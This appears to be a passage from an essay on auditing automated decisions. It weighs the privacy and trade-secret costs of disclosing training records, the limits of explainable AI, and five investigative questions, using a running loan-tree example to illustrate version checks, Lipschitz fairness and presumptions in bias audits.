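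These checks are formal, and Azarang says they don't measure whether the approver thought about the matter. The trees with cut-offs of 26 and 34 could both pass all four. Passing can justify releasing a tree, but to justify its rule, the bank would have to say how well the rule predicts repayment, who is harmed by its mistakes and why that is acceptable. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that most research on explainable AI is meant to help people judge whether a decision is justified. People still have to make that judgement once they have an explanation.

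### What disclosure costs

Detailed records threaten privacy. Cobbe and colleagues warn that they could expose marginalised or vulnerable people if they leaked, and could attract police and surveillance agencies. A causal account of training may also involve other people's data. If the bank used an income cut-off of 34, it could truthfully tell a refused applicant with an income of 30 that she would have got the loan if a certain borrower with an income of 48 had not been in the training data. That would reveal the borrower's income and repayment history, whereas a counterfactual about the applicant's own income would reveal nothing about anyone else's.

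Disclosure can also expose trade secrets, and companies guard the origins of their rules especially closely. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and held intellectual property in it. Selbst and Barocas answer that a company can document its choices without disclosing the model. Because the documents might still reveal the company's business strategy, they suggest that some could remain private until a regulator or court needs them. This would work for regulators and courts, but applicants would have to rely on them to request the documents.

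Explanations can also create false confidence. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" for policymakers who want transparency. Where appropriate, they prefer models that people can interpret directly, even if these are less accurate. Wood cites an image classifier whose heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to the classification, looked almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

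Wood mainly worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and neglect the training of handlers. When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians, the crew had a state-of-the-art combat system. Wood blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed. Records carry a similar risk. Cobbe and colleagues caution that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place, and that too many can make the useful ones hard to find.

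### Five questions and the traces they need

How much an investigator needs to know about origins depends on what she is trying to establish.

| Question | Trace that helps to answer it | Are tests of behaviour enough? | Is a causal account of training necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the organisation use the approved version? | Digests of the approved and running versions, linked to the decision log | No, because different versions can give the same answers in a test | No |
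| Does the system treat like cases alike? | Outputs for matched cases and for groups | Largely, once someone decides which differences matter | No, though it may help to correct a problem |
| Did the developer obtain the data lawfully? | Records of sources, permissions and licences | Rarely | No |
| Who made the faulty choice? | A development record with names, dates and reasons | No | Often, to show that the choice caused the harm |
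| Will the rule fail in new conditions? | Tests in those conditions, and records of what the training data covered | Only if testers can reproduce the conditions and know the right answers | Not always, but it helps, along with knowledge of how the data arose |

Suppose a regulator approves the loan tree with a cut-off of 26 and the bank runs the one with 34. Comparing the digests of the two files would reveal the switch, but only to someone with access to both. Azarang examined 15 public software projects that used tools for linking each release to verifiable evidence of how it was built. Seven published only source code on the site studied, so nobody could check the link there. Of another seven, whose releases could be measured, five had made the link properly.

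Cen and Alur express the requirement to treat like cases alike as

D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where d measures how different two people are, D measures how different their results are, and L limits how fast results may change as people differ. Every sharp cut-off breaks this rule. An applicant on 26,000 gets an estimated chance of repayment of 0 from the loan tree, and an applicant on 26,010 gets 0.83. Whatever the value of L, two applicants can be close enough to the cut-off to exceed it. An auditor might instead decide that gender should not count, which sets d to 0 for two people who differ only in gender, so that any difference in their scores is a violation. Training records can't make that decision for her.

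The auditor must also decide whether to presume that a tool is fair or biased. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, using enough data for statistical significance, but Cen and Alur point out that the requirement doesn't specify which presumption to start from. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 50 men and 24 of 50 women. If the tool were neutral, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so an auditor who presumes fairness would not find bias. With 300 of 500 men and 240 of 500 women, the same gap would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Presuming fairness therefore rewards an employer for handing over little data, whereas presuming bias until the employer proved otherwise would give it a reason to hand over more.

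Whether a developer obtained data lawfully doesn't depend on what the data did to the model. If a hospital used patients' records without a legal basis, it broke the law even if removing them from the training data would leave every prediction unchanged. A court might still want an estimate of the records' influence when it sets damages.

To find out who made a faulty choice, Cobbe and colleagues distinguish the managers who commission a system, the developers who build it and the users who make decisions with it. A good record could have identified who chose cost as the hospital algorithm's label, but researchers had to train models on other labels to show how much that choice mattered. Sometimes the fault lies in how people use a system, not in its training. Selbst and Barocas describe a Chicago police list of the 400 people a model rated most likely to be involved in violent crime. The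 city sought money for the project by promising more social services for the people on it, but then used the list only for surveillance.

The strongest reason to investigate a rule's origin is to predict failure in new conditions. Testers could have submitted a thousand invented asthmatics to the pneumonia model and learned only that it rated them as low risk. The danger was recognised because of what doctors knew about the patients' care, which no calculation of each patient's influence on the rule would have uncovered. Even a full explanation can't cover everything a system will meet. Wood discusses a drone sent to map unknown tunnels, whose operators can't say exactly what it will do because they don't know what it will find.
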